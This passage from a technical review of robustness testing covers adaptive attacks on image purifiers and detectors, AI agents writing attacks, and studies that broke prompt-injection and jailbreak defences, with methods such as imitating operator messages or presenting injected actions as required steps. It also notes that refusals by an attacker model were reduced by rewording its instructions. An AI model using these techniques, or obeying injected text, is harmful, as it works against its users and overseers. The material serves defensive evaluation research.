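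But no outside attacker can know random noise that the system has yet to generate. The test with fixed noise therefore shows how much of the defence depends on unpredictability, and not how often a real attack would succeed at the first attempt. How much protection unpredictability gives depends on the number of attempts. If an altered image fools the system with probability $p$ each time, the chance of at least one success in $n$ independent attempts is

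$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

An altered image that fools a randomised system 10% of the time will usually fail a single test, but an attacker who submits it ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) therefore argue in *DiffHammer* that testing each image once understates the risk. A test that allows ten attempts also needs a baseline error rate for unaltered images, because a randomised system sometimes mislabels those too. An unaltered photograph with a 2% chance of being mislabelled on each attempt has an 18% chance of being mislabelled at least once in ten.

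In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) corrected both problems. They found faults in the gradient calculations of all earlier attacks on these purifiers, such as rounding errors that made the attack and the defence use slightly different time steps. They also counted an attack as successful if any of several purifications led to a wrong label. Robust accuracy dropped below 17.19%. The features that DiffAttack and DiffHammer had added to the standard attack made it weaker, which supports the advice to start simple.

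Kassis and colleagues then tried to repair the defence by purifying several copies of each image and taking a majority vote. This helped somewhat against attacks with the usual limit on how much each pixel can change. A different attack, which makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels, reduced accuracy to about 0% even with the vote. That attack limits how different the image looks instead of how much any pixel changes, so the 0% isn't directly comparable with the figures in the table.

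Newer purifiers are claimed to resist this attack. *TARO* (2026) reports that two standard purifiers fell to 0.0% in its tests, while its own method remained substantially more robust. However, these results come from the method's designers, and DiffPure's designers also reported good results at this stage. Defences that nobody has seriously attacked deserve still more caution. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) notes that no published adaptive attack has broken the two main diffusion-based purifiers for text, but it describes such an attack as a straightforward extension that researchers have yet to address.

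### Whether software can do this work

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have worked against all thirteen defences. This is a good argument against relying on a fixed program such as AutoAttack. It does not apply to an AI agent that reads a defence's code and writes a new attack, because the agent can choose a strategy for each defence.

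AutoAdvExBench tests such agents on 75 defences. Of these, 51 are implementations from published research, and 24 are simplified versions from a self-study course, written to be easy to analyse. The agent receives the code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered images. The agent breaks a defence if accuracy on the altered images is less than half the accuracy on the unaltered ones. The table shows the results that Carlini and colleagues presented at a conference in July 2025.

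| Attacker | Course versions broken | Published code broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

Sonnet 3.5 and Opus 4 did almost equally well on the course versions, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many of the real ones. A tester who wants to know whether an agent can find weaknesses in a real system should therefore test it on real code.

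An earlier version of the paper shows where the agents got stuck. Of the 51 published defences, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 running in the required form, obtained a gradient for 22, carried out a one-step attack on 13 and completed a full attack on 11. Some failures had nothing to do with robustness. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that version doesn't have. Other failures were closer to what Tramèr and colleagues had in mind. When a defence masked its gradients, the agent never correctly worked out how to get around the masking. In one case, it replaced a missing derivative with the sum of the image's pixels, which gave the attack no useful direction.

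These results contradict the 2020 claim if it means that only people can design adaptive attacks. They are also more than a year old, and agents have improved considerably since then, so 37% is more likely to be too low than too high for current agents. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents with access to more than 30 existing attacks on language models wrote new ones that outperformed them all. The agents could compute the models' gradients and score each new version automatically, so this result is better evidence that agents can improve an attack than that they can work out why an unfamiliar defence resists one.

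Anyone can easily verify an agent's success by running the defence on the altered images. Its failure is much weaker evidence about the defence, because the agent may have struggled with old software or given up too early. Attacks in the earlier version cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so it makes sense to run an agent first and save human effort for the defences it can't break.

### When the attacker knows less

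Few defences survive an attacker with full knowledge. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) names two that do, both with serious limits. Adversarial training scales poorly to large models and doesn't protect against kinds of change not used in training. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and can prove that no change below a certain size will alter the answer, but that size is typically too small for a person to notice.

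Designers of other defences reply that an attacker with unlimited knowledge is unrealistic. Outsiders rarely have a system's weights, and a defence that fails against someone who has them may still stop everyone else. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) examines this possibility by testing nine defences against black-box attackers of increasing strength. The reply is fair as long as designers claim protection only against attackers with limited knowledge. Anyone who departs from Kerckhoffs's principle has to say what the attacker doesn't know and why it will stay secret. Fresh random noise is easy to keep secret, but attackers can read a network's design if it was described in a published paper.

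Carlini and Wagner consider a partial-knowledge test informative only if the zero-knowledge attacker fails and the perfect-knowledge attacker succeeds. Otherwise the test's result is already known, because extra knowledge never weakens an attacker. A designer therefore has to run the other two tests to know whether the partial-knowledge test is informative.

The attacker in the partial test must still adapt the attack to the defence using everything they know. Carlini and Wagner have their limited-knowledge attacker train a copy of the detector the way its designers did, on a separate dataset of similar size and quality, and design the attack against that copy. Running old attacks while withholding the weights would only repeat the zero-knowledge test.

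Even a well-designed transfer attack is a weak test. Tramèr and colleagues observe that the best ones typically succeed less than half the time, so these attacks usually can't disprove a claim of robust accuracy below about 50%. The k-Winners-Take-All paper called transfer from an independently trained copy the strongest black-box attack, yet the true robust accuracy of its adversarially trained network was close to zero. If the threat model allows queries, the test should include attacks that use them.

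Finally, the test should show how quickly protection disappears as the attacker learns more. The following results for a detector are invented:

| What the attacker has | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| No knowledge of the detector | 98% |
| A copy trained on 1,000 similar images | 90% |
| A copy trained on 50,000 similar images | 35% |
| The detector's own weights | 0% |

If 50,000 suitable images are available to download, any attacker can train the better copy without stealing anything. The system's owner should then plan for 35% detection, even though the designers could truthfully advertise 90% against an attacker without the weights.

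## Adaptive tests of language-model defences

Most attacks on language models are jailbreaks or prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user gets the model to produce something its developer forbids. In a prompt injection, an outsider's hidden instructions redirect a model that is working for a user. To test a defence against either, the tester has to search for a text that defeats it. Gradients, which helped to break most of the image defences in the previous section, are a poor guide in that search.

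### Why gradients are unreliable on text

An attacker can change a colour value by a tiny amount in whichever direction the gradient indicates. A language model instead reads tokens from a fixed vocabulary, with nothing halfway between one token and another. The model converts each token into a list of numbers before processing it, so the attacker can compute a gradient for those numbers. But a step along the gradient nearly always ends at numbers that match no token, and the attacker then has to move to a real token some distance away.

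Suppose a single number $z$ represented each token, and the attacker wanted to lower the loss $(z - 1.2)^2$. At a token with $z$ = 1.0, the loss is 0.04 and the gradient is negative, so raising $z$ slightly would lower the loss. But if the next token up has $z$ = 1.8, switching to it raises the loss to 0.36.

GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), a widely used gradient-based attack on language models, uses the gradient only to shortlist token substitutions. At each step, it tries a batch of them on the model and keeps the one that most raises the probability of a chosen reply, such as "Sure, I can help". Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) note in *The Attacker Moves Second* that GCG takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total, to optimise only 20 tokens.

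Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, compared GCG with TAP (tree of attacks with pruning), which needs only the target's outputs. In TAP, one language model writes several attacks, another scores the target's responses, and the first revises the most promising attempts. The researchers used both methods to try to make Qwen3-4B, a small open model, carry out malicious actions in 80 scenarios. TAP's best version succeeded 45.2% of the time and GCG's best version 24.1%. On the scenarios they checked, GCG did no worse when they replaced its gradient-based shortlist with randomly chosen tokens (about 33% success, compared with 25%), so the gradient had apparently contributed very little.

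Gradient-based attacks still work on some targets. One version of GCG matched or beat TAP on office tasks, and a gradient-based attack by Nasr and colleagues broke one defence 96% of the time. But GCG needs the model's weights, and its attacks rarely transfer to other companies' models. GCG attacks that Hofer and colleagues optimised on Qwen3-4B worked less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A failed gradient-based attack is therefore weak evidence that a language model's defence is sound.

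### How fixed collections became the usual test

Designers of language-model defences had no attack like PGD, which is dependable and takes little compute, so they relied on static attack sets. According to Nasr and colleagues, they usually reused prompts that had worked on earlier models, ran a general attack with a small budget, or did both. Few designed an attack to target their own defence, although this had become normal for image defences by 2020.

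Many tests of prompt injection use AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles email, bank accounts, travel bookings and workplace messages. Each scenario combines a user's request with a malicious task that an attacker has hidden in the material the agent reads. A program checks whether the agent carried out the malicious task, for example by looking for an email the attacker wanted it to send. AgentDojo supplies ready-made attack texts, so anyone can easily run the same test and compare results.

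Designers can also train their defences on texts very similar to those in the test. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-2025, attacks like those in the test no longer succeeded against new frontier models. That was little reason to think the models were secure. When Nasr and colleagues ran AgentDojo's standard attack on GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, it never succeeded, but their adaptive search succeeded in 75% of scenarios.

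### Propose, score, select, update

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations published their attacks on twelve defences. They describe an adaptive attack as a loop of four steps: proposing texts, scoring how well each works, selecting the best, and updating the method before the next round. They used four forms of this loop.

| Form | What proposes the text | Score | What changes between rounds |
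|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | GCG's shortlist of substitutions | The model's loss | The text |
| Reinforcement learning | A language model that learns during the attack | A formula chosen for each defence, such as the probability of the wanted words | The attacking model's weights |
| Evolutionary search | A language model that rewrites earlier attempts | Another model's rating from 1 to 10 | The pool of attempts |
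| People | Contest participants | A check of what the agent did | The participant's approach |

In the reinforcement-learning attack, the attacking model writes a text, sees the defended system's response and the score, and tries again, for five rounds. The best score counts. The researchers ran 32 such sessions, or 160 attempts, for each case and adjusted the attacking model's weights to favour what had scored well. The model had no safety training, so it didn't refuse the work, and the researchers gave it the methodology section of the paper that described the defence.

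Stopping such an attack too early can make a defence look stronger than it is. The attack on a defence called Data Sentinel failed at first because the system rejected all its simple attempts. Midway through training, the attacker found a few texts that partly worked and quickly refined them into one that exploited details of the defence.

The evolutionary search allows up to 800 queries per scenario. It keeps several separate pools of attempts and sorts them by length and variety, so that one early success doesn't displace different approaches. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites a sample of the attempts using their scores and the target's responses. Scoring attempts from 1 to 10 separates near misses from complete failures, which a yes-or-no result would not do.

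The contest offered $20,000 in prizes and drew over 500 participants, who attacked agents in 40 challenges. They could watch an agent's reasoning and actions, but didn't know whether it had a defence.

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of attacker access: the model's weights and gradients, its output scores, or only the text it generates. At every level, they assume the attacker has plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether the defences could be broken, not how much computation that would take.

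### The twelve defences

The table gives the success rates of fixed attacks and of an automated adaptive attack. For Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, MELON and the four filtering defences, the researchers measured both rates themselves, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the protected model and AgentDojo's standard attack as the fixed attack. Some of these defences did worse with other models. MetaSecAlign is itself a specially trained model, and its 2% is the reported rate for AgentDojo's fixed attacks.

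| Type | Defence | Aimed at | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Prompt injection | 28% | 99% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt injection | 21% | 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | Jailbreaks | – | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Jailbreaks | – | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | Prompt injection | – | 100% |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | Prompt injection | 2% | 96% |
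| Filtering | Protect AI | Prompt injection | 15% | 90% |
| Filtering | PromptGuard | Prompt injection | 26% | 94% |
| Filtering | PIGuard | Prompt injection | 0% | 71% |
| Filtering | Model Armor | Prompt injection | 28% | 90% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Prompt injection | Near zero, according to its designers | Every case |
| Secret knowledge | MELON | Prompt injection | 0% | 89% |

Prompting defences add instructions that remind the model what to obey. Prompt Sandwiching, for example, repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Repeating the request didn't stop successful attacks, because they presented the malicious action as a step the agent had to complete before it could fulfil that request.

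Training defences use examples of attacks to teach the model to resist them. The attacker usually got past these defences by imitating messages from the system's operator. Nasr and colleagues compare this failure to that of early image defences that trained models on a fixed set of adversarial inputs instead of generating new ones during training.

Filtering defences are detectors, mostly small classifiers. Many of the attack texts that got past them read like routine office notes, and a detector strict enough to flag those texts would also flag many real notes.

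The last two defences rely on a test that the attacker supposedly can't anticipate. MELON runs the agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise the material. If both runs lead to the same action, the instruction for it probably came from the material, so MELON raises an alarm. A search that used no information about MELON still succeeded 76% of the time with Llama-3.3-70B as the protected model. When the search used full details of MELON, it soon found texts whose instructions applied only in the normal run, and its success rate rose to 95%.

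### Comparing defences with no defence

These rates can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original test where they could, so the tasks, models and attacks differ. For example, the attacker only had to make the model produce a certain phrase to beat StruQ, whereas beating PIGuard meant getting an agent to take a particular action without alerting the detector. PIGuard's 71% therefore doesn't show that it is stronger than StruQ.

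Comparing each defence with no defence under the same search is more informative. The last column gives the share of users' tasks that the agent completed.

| Defence | Attack success, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Attack success, GPT-5 Mini | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 90% | 81% | 39% |
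| PromptGuard | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 89% | 71% | 58% |

PIGuard reduced the attack success rate on Gemini the most, but the agent then completed only about half as many tasks. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defences offer no improvement over an undefended model. The Gemini results fit this conclusion, but Spotlighting lowered the rate for GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47% without reducing the number of tasks completed. The researchers expect that running several parallel searches per scenario would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they don't report testing this. Results varied a lot between runs of the search, so with only one run per scenario, one defence can look better than another by chance.

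### People against the search

The contest and the search had 29 scenarios in common. The search succeeded in 69% of them, and at least one person succeeded in every one. People as a group also needed fewer queries.

The comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred tried each scenario and the search ran only once. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them, and the other two did worse than the search. The result is good evidence that the search misses attacks that people can find, but not that a typical person is a better attacker than the search.

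The contest's success rates per submission are harder to interpret. For one Gemini model, 12.8% of submissions succeeded without the Protect AI detector and 32.5% with it. The detector is unlikely to have made attacks easier. Participants earned more for shorter texts, so those who found a working attack had reason to keep submitting shorter versions of it, and each success raised the rate.

According to the paper, participants beat every challenge, though its tables list a success rate of 0.0% for a few, including GPT-5 with the Protect AI detector. A single success among 3,000 submissions would round to 0.0%. The platform also required the agent to finish both the user's task and the attacker's, a stricter rule than the one used for the paper's main results.

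### How realistic the attacker was

The designers of the twelve defences don't appear to have published replies. Most of the successful searches needed far fewer than 800 queries, which weakens the objection that few real attackers can make that many. The median number of queries before the first success was between 13 and 46 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, depending on the defence, and between 38 and 110 on GPT-5 Mini. A limit of 100 queries would have stopped some attacks on GPT-5 Mini but few on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reinforcement-learning attack is less realistic for an ordinary criminal, since it requires training a language model.

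The search also received each detector's confidence score and decision, which a real system would normally keep private, so the 71% for PIGuard applies to an unusually well-informed attacker. But attackers can succeed with much less feedback. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a contest in which participants attacked an email assistant without seeing its responses. The second-placed team still solved 36 levels, and said that its experience of building injection detectors had helped. One of the winners pointed out that a real attacker would first test on their own account.

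The attacks also exploited errors in the scoring. Against StruQ, the score rose with the probability that the model would produce the target phrase. The attacking model raised this probability by repeating a string many times, because language models tend to continue repetitions. This earned a high score without showing that the attack had got past the defence. Nasr and colleagues checked all successful attacks by hand to exclude such cases. Testers who rely on an automated judge need similar checks.

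Nasr and colleagues argue that detectors are still useful against unsophisticated attackers. Their results support this more strongly for some detectors than for others. AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded 30% of the time against undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro. PIGuard cut this to 0% and Protect AI to 15%, but the rate was still 26% with PromptGuard and 28% with Model Armor. On this evidence, a company could justify using PIGuard against copied attacks if it could accept the loss of ordinary work.

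### Limiting what injected text can do

CaMeL, a design that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, doesn't depend on recognising malicious text. One language model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model reads the untrusted material but can't take actions. It only returns values, such as a date or an address, for the program to use.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to find the date of the next staff meeting in her inbox and add it to her calendar. The plan is to search the inbox, extract the date and create the event. An email telling the assistant to forward her files has no effect, because no step forwards anything. The email could still supply a false date. If the plan involved sending a file to an address found in an email, a false address could expose the file, so CaMeL also records where each value came from and checks the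 value against security rules before using it.

Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar designs out of their tests because the attack would be certain to fail in most of the test scenarios. They also note that such designs suit a limited range of tasks. For example, an assistant told to "do what the to-do list in this email says" can't write a complete plan before reading the email. The researchers suggest testing these designs on tasks where the right actions depend partly on untrusted text. A high score on other tasks wouldn't show how well the design works when untrusted text has to influence the assistant's actions.

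*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes testing such a design against other attacks, in which the attacker knows the security rules and tries to falsify the record of where data came from, trick the user into approving an action, or extract information indirectly through permitted actions. According to the paper, it is an open question whether designs that restrict actions would withstand strong attacks of this kind.

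*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence set-ups against an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets from a model over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that held used ordinary program code to check each response before the user saw it, and no secret leaked in 15,000 attacks. The result is strong, but the problem was narrow because the programmer knew exactly which secrets to look for. No such list exists of all the emails that an assistant should not send.

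### Later tests of the same kind

Other researchers have also found that adaptive attacks succeed much more often than fixed ones, though the gap varies. Before the study of twelve defences appeared, Zhan, Fang and colleagues had bypassed eight defences more than half of the time in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful fixed attack on each defence with the most successful adaptive one. On Qwen3-4B, the fixed attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time on average and the adaptive ones 41.8%. The gap was smaller on Llama-3.1-8B, at 11.5 points.

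PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign were among the defences that did best against the fixed attacks. Adaptive attacks on them succeeded at most 50.0% of the time, well below the rates that Nasr and colleagues reported for the same three defences. "Above 90%" is therefore not a general estimate of how often adaptive attacks succeed. The lower figure doesn't show that the earlier ones were wrong, because the protected models and the attacks were different.

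The strength of the attacking model explains part of such differences. Hofer and colleagues ran TAP with GPT-5-mini and then with GPT-5 as the attacker. The attack's success rate on Qwen3-4B rose from 10.7% to 45.2% when the attack text had to work across many tasks, but only from 36.6% to 44.6% when it targeted one task at a time.

A safety-trained attacker model may also refuse to attack. With GPT-5-mini as the attacker, about 47% of outcomes were at first refusals or empty texts. The model sometimes wrote an injection that warned the target not to trust it. Changing the attacker's instructions reduced refusals and empty texts to about 23%. A tester who doesn't check for refusals could easily mistake them for evidence that the defence is strong.

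Kurakin and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, built a stronger attacker from 16 agents working in eight teams. The agents share notes and can see each other's best attempts. Each agent may test 20 texts on the target model, for a total of 320 queries. In each of 100 scenarios, the goal was to make the target take a specific action unrelated to the user's request, with every detail correct. The table shows the share of scenarios in which the target resisted for 150 queries.

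| Target | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 11% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 73% | 34% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% | 87% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 7% | 5% |

A tester with only the Flash models would have concluded that Gemini 4 Argon was immune. When Argon was also the attacker and used all 320 queries, the target resisted in only 66% of scenarios. The result therefore depends on having an attacker about as capable as the target, and a test may need repeating when a better attacker becomes available.

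The actions in these scenarios were mostly harmless, such as recording someone's blood pressure. Kurakin and colleagues chose them to measure whether a model follows instructions from the wrong source, separately from whether it recognises harm. A model might resist a harmful instruction more often, so the results don't estimate how often an attacker could steal data. The researchers also switched off the extra defences that protect Gemini in Google's products. A separate test kept those defences on and used a different attacker with a limit of 25 queries. In that test, the method broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in only 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios.

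### Large public contests

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on another large contest, in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts to inject instructions into agents built on 13 frontier models. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

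Contests bring in ideas that an automated search might never try, but their results soon go out of date. According to Kurakin and colleagues, by autumn 2026 attacks from this contest's platform worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. These were old attacks replayed on new models, so they had in effect become another static attack set. The swarm's success against Gemini 4 Argon shows that such a replay may be a poor guide to how well new attacks will work.

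### Developers' own results in 2026

Some developers now publish results that show how attack success rises with repeated attempts. VentureBeat reports figures from the system card, or safety report, that Anthropic released with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. When the model worked on code, the attack failed in all 200 attempts. When it operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. A single figure for the model would have hidden the difference in risk between these two uses.

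Later models did better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios for Claude Opus 5, again from Anthropic's card. The card also includes a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, which Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes:

| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
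|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe an attacking model that OpenAI trained by self-play. The attacker earns a reward when its injection works, and the defending models earn one when they resist and finish the user's task. As the defenders improve, the attacker has to find new methods. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks, so the researchers trained it against many defenders. On scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' contest, with OpenAI's own GPT-5.1 as the target, GPT-Red found more successful attacks than the human participants had.

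OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. How robust that model looks depends on the test:

- When the researchers replayed the contest's human attacks, none worked.
- When GPT-Red attacked the model directly in the contest's scenarios, its average success rate was below 4%.
- On attacks and types of task that OpenAI had kept out of training, including GPT-Red's strongest attacks, the model's success rate ranged from just over 50% to 89%.

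The first result comes from a fixed set of attacks, and the second from an attacker whose methods the model had been trained against. The third comes from the most demanding test. Wallace and colleagues say that robustness is far from solved.

OpenAI reports steady progress between successive models, but the Gray Swan benchmark in Anthropic's card shows almost none between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The reported rates may be compatible, because 20% within 15 attempts is about 1.5% per attempt if the attempts are independent. The disagreement about progress is harder to explain. GPT-5.6 may have learned to resist GPT-Red's methods without becoming much better at resisting others, or the two sets of scenarios may differ. An outside tester could investigate by running both attacks on both companies' models.

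## Testing against unforeseen attacks and repeating tests as attackers change

An unforeseen attack is a kind of attack that the defender did not use when building or training the defence. Testers cannot use attacks that do not exist yet, but they can withhold some existing kinds from training and see whether the defence works against them. OpenAI withheld some attacks from GPT-5.6's training for this purpose.

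### Holding out a whole family

The tester first sorts known attacks into families by how they work. For a photo classifier, the families might be small pixel changes, warping, recolouring, simulated weather and printed patches. The developers build the defence using some families, and the tester attacks it with the others. The tester repeats this with a different family withheld each time to find out which ones the defence can handle without having seen them.

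As with disguised text, randomly splitting the attacked images into training and test sets doesn't show whether a defence works against unforeseen attacks. If adversarial snow appears in both sets, the defence can pass by learning what that particular snow looks like.

In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) compared how well detectors of adversarial patches work on patches they were trained on and on patches they had not seen. They pasted ten patches onto photographs from two collections, COCO and ImageNet, and trained each detector on clean images and images with one of the patches. They then tested it on new photographs with either the same patch or one of the other nine. The table shows the average accuracy of a linear classifier that used features from two image networks, VGG16 and a vision transformer (ViT).

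| Features | Photographs | Same patch as in training | New patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | COCO | 97.8% | 71.2% |
| ViT | COCO | 96.8% | 79.9% |
| VGG16 | ImageNet | 97.9% | 69.3% |
| ViT | ImageNet | 96.5% | 76.9% |

Guessing would score about 50% if half the test images had a patch, so detectors that looked almost perfect on familiar patches were only moderately useful on new ones. Testing on new patches also changes which detector to choose. A developer who relied on a random split would have picked VGG16 combined with AdaBoost, which scored highest on familiar patches, with 99.3% on COCO, but AdaBoost was among the methods that lost the most accuracy on new patches.

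Even the results in the last column may be too optimistic, because all ten patches came from one earlier collection, whose makers had optimised them against the same three networks. Kumar and Agarwal therefore withheld individual patches, but none that were made by a different method.

The held-out family of attacks also has to be kept from the developers. If they adjust the defence after seeing the test results and then test again, they gradually fit it to the attacks that were meant to be unseen. The simplest precaution is to withhold two groups of attacks, one for tuning and one for the final test.

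### ImageNet-UA

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built a standard test of this kind, called ImageNet-UA. It assumes that developers may train on the usual $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ pixel changes and withholds six other attacks:

- $\ell_1$ limits the sum of all the changes to the pixel values.
- Elastic warps the image.
- JPEG changes the compressed form of the image instead of its pixels.
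- Fog and Snow add simulated weather.
- Gabor covers the image with a striped kind of noise.

Each attack uses gradients to find the most harmful version of its distortion. The snow attack, for example, adjusts the brightness and direction of the flakes, and light adversarial snow does more damage than heavy random snow.

Comparing such different attacks requires a common scale of strength, since a warp of size 4 and a fog of size 4 have nothing in common. Kang and colleagues compare each attack with a model that developers trained specifically to resist it. The weakest setting in the range is the largest distortion that such a model can handle almost as well as clean images. The strongest is the point at which its accuracy drops below 25% or people can no longer recognise the image. Within this range, they choose six sizes, $\epsilon_1$ to $\epsilon_6$, that are about as difficult as a reference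 series of $\ell_\infty$ attacks. A model's score against attack $A$ is its Unforeseen Attack Robustness:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \epsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}(A, \epsilon_k)}$$

Here $\mathrm{Acc}$ is the accuracy of the model under test, and $\mathrm{ATA}$ is the best accuracy achieved by training against $A$. If a model's six accuracies under fog add up to 150 points and the six corresponding ATA values add up to 300, its UAR is 50. According to OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019), a score near 100 means the model does about as well as a defence designed with advance knowledge of the attack.

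Tests need a wide range of distortion sizes because a narrow range can reverse the conclusion. One model trained on $\ell_2$ changes seemed to resist small warps, but larger warps showed that its robustness to $\ell_2$ changes had not carried over to warping. OpenAI also recommends calibrating against strong models, because an attack with a large budget uses all of it only when the defence is strong, whereas an undefended model fails long before the distortion becomes obvious.

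Kang and colleagues trained models on 100 ImageNet classes. In the table, the mean UAR covers the six withheld attacks. The budgets are for colour values that range from 0 to 255, so an $\ell_2$ budget of 2,400 lets the attacker change every colour value by about 6.

| Training | Clean accuracy | UAR against $\ell_\infty$ | Mean UAR, withheld attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
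| $\ell_\infty$, budget 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| $\ell_\infty$, budget 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| $\ell_\infty$, budget 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| $\ell_\infty$, budget 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| $\ell_2$, budget 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| Both, budgets 8 and 2,400 | 76.5% | 80.0 | 50.8 |

Training against small pixel changes clearly helps against other attacks up to a budget of 8. Beyond that, the model keeps improving against $\ell_\infty$ attacks for a while but gets worse against the withheld ones. A tester who ran only $\ell_\infty$ attacks would choose the model with a budget of 16 over the one with a budget of 4, even though it scores lower on average against the withheld attacks. Training on both $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ changes took twice as much computation as $\ell_2$ training alone and barely raised the score.

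### The revised benchmark

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (first version 2019) later rewrote the paper under the same title and expanded the collection to 19 attacks. Eight form the test, and the other eleven are available for tuning defences. The new attacks include overlaid wood grain, coloured polygons, uneven pixelation and a "glitch" that shifts the colours in horizontal bars. People recognised 91.2% of the attacked images, compared with 95.4% of clean ones, but only 80.2% of those altered by the glitch attack. The new score is a model's average accuracy under the eight test attacks at medium strength.

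Kaufmann and colleagues recommend $\ell_2$ training as the stronger starting point against unforeseen attacks because it raised a ResNet-50 network's score to 13.9%, compared with 10.0% for $\ell_\infty$ training. Their results for individual attacks weaken this argument. The last column below is an average of those results.

| Training of ResNet-50 | All eight attacks | JPEG | The other seven |
|---|---|---|---|
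| Ordinary | 1.6% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| $\ell_\infty$, budget 8/255 | 10.0% | 6.9% | 10.4% |
| $\ell_2$, budget 5 | 13.9% | 39.7% | 10.2% |

The whole advantage of $\ell_2$ training in this comparison comes from the JPEG attack. On the other seven attacks, the two methods are practically equal. An average over attack families can hide that a defence has improved against only one of them, so reports should always include the individual results alongside it.

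The attacker must also optimise the withheld distortions. When Kaufmann and colleagues applied the same eight distortions without optimising them, the ordinary ResNet-50 scored 55.2% and the $\ell_2$-trained one 43.2%. With optimisation, the $\ell_2$-trained network did much better than the ordinary one. A test with random fog and snow measures how well a system copes with bad weather. Here it would have given a higher score to the network that is weaker against an attacker.

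DINOv2, a large model without adversarial training, has the highest score on the benchmark, 27.7%. It also kept 15.3% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 4/255, but two of AutoAttack's components reduced this to zero. The same components lowered the accuracy of the $\ell_\infty$-trained ResNet-50 only from 38.9% to 33.8%. An unfamiliar attack, like a familiar one, can fail because it is badly optimised. All of the benchmark's attacks use PGD to optimise their distortions, so part of DINOv2's lead may come from gradients that misdirect PGD.

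### When robustness carries over

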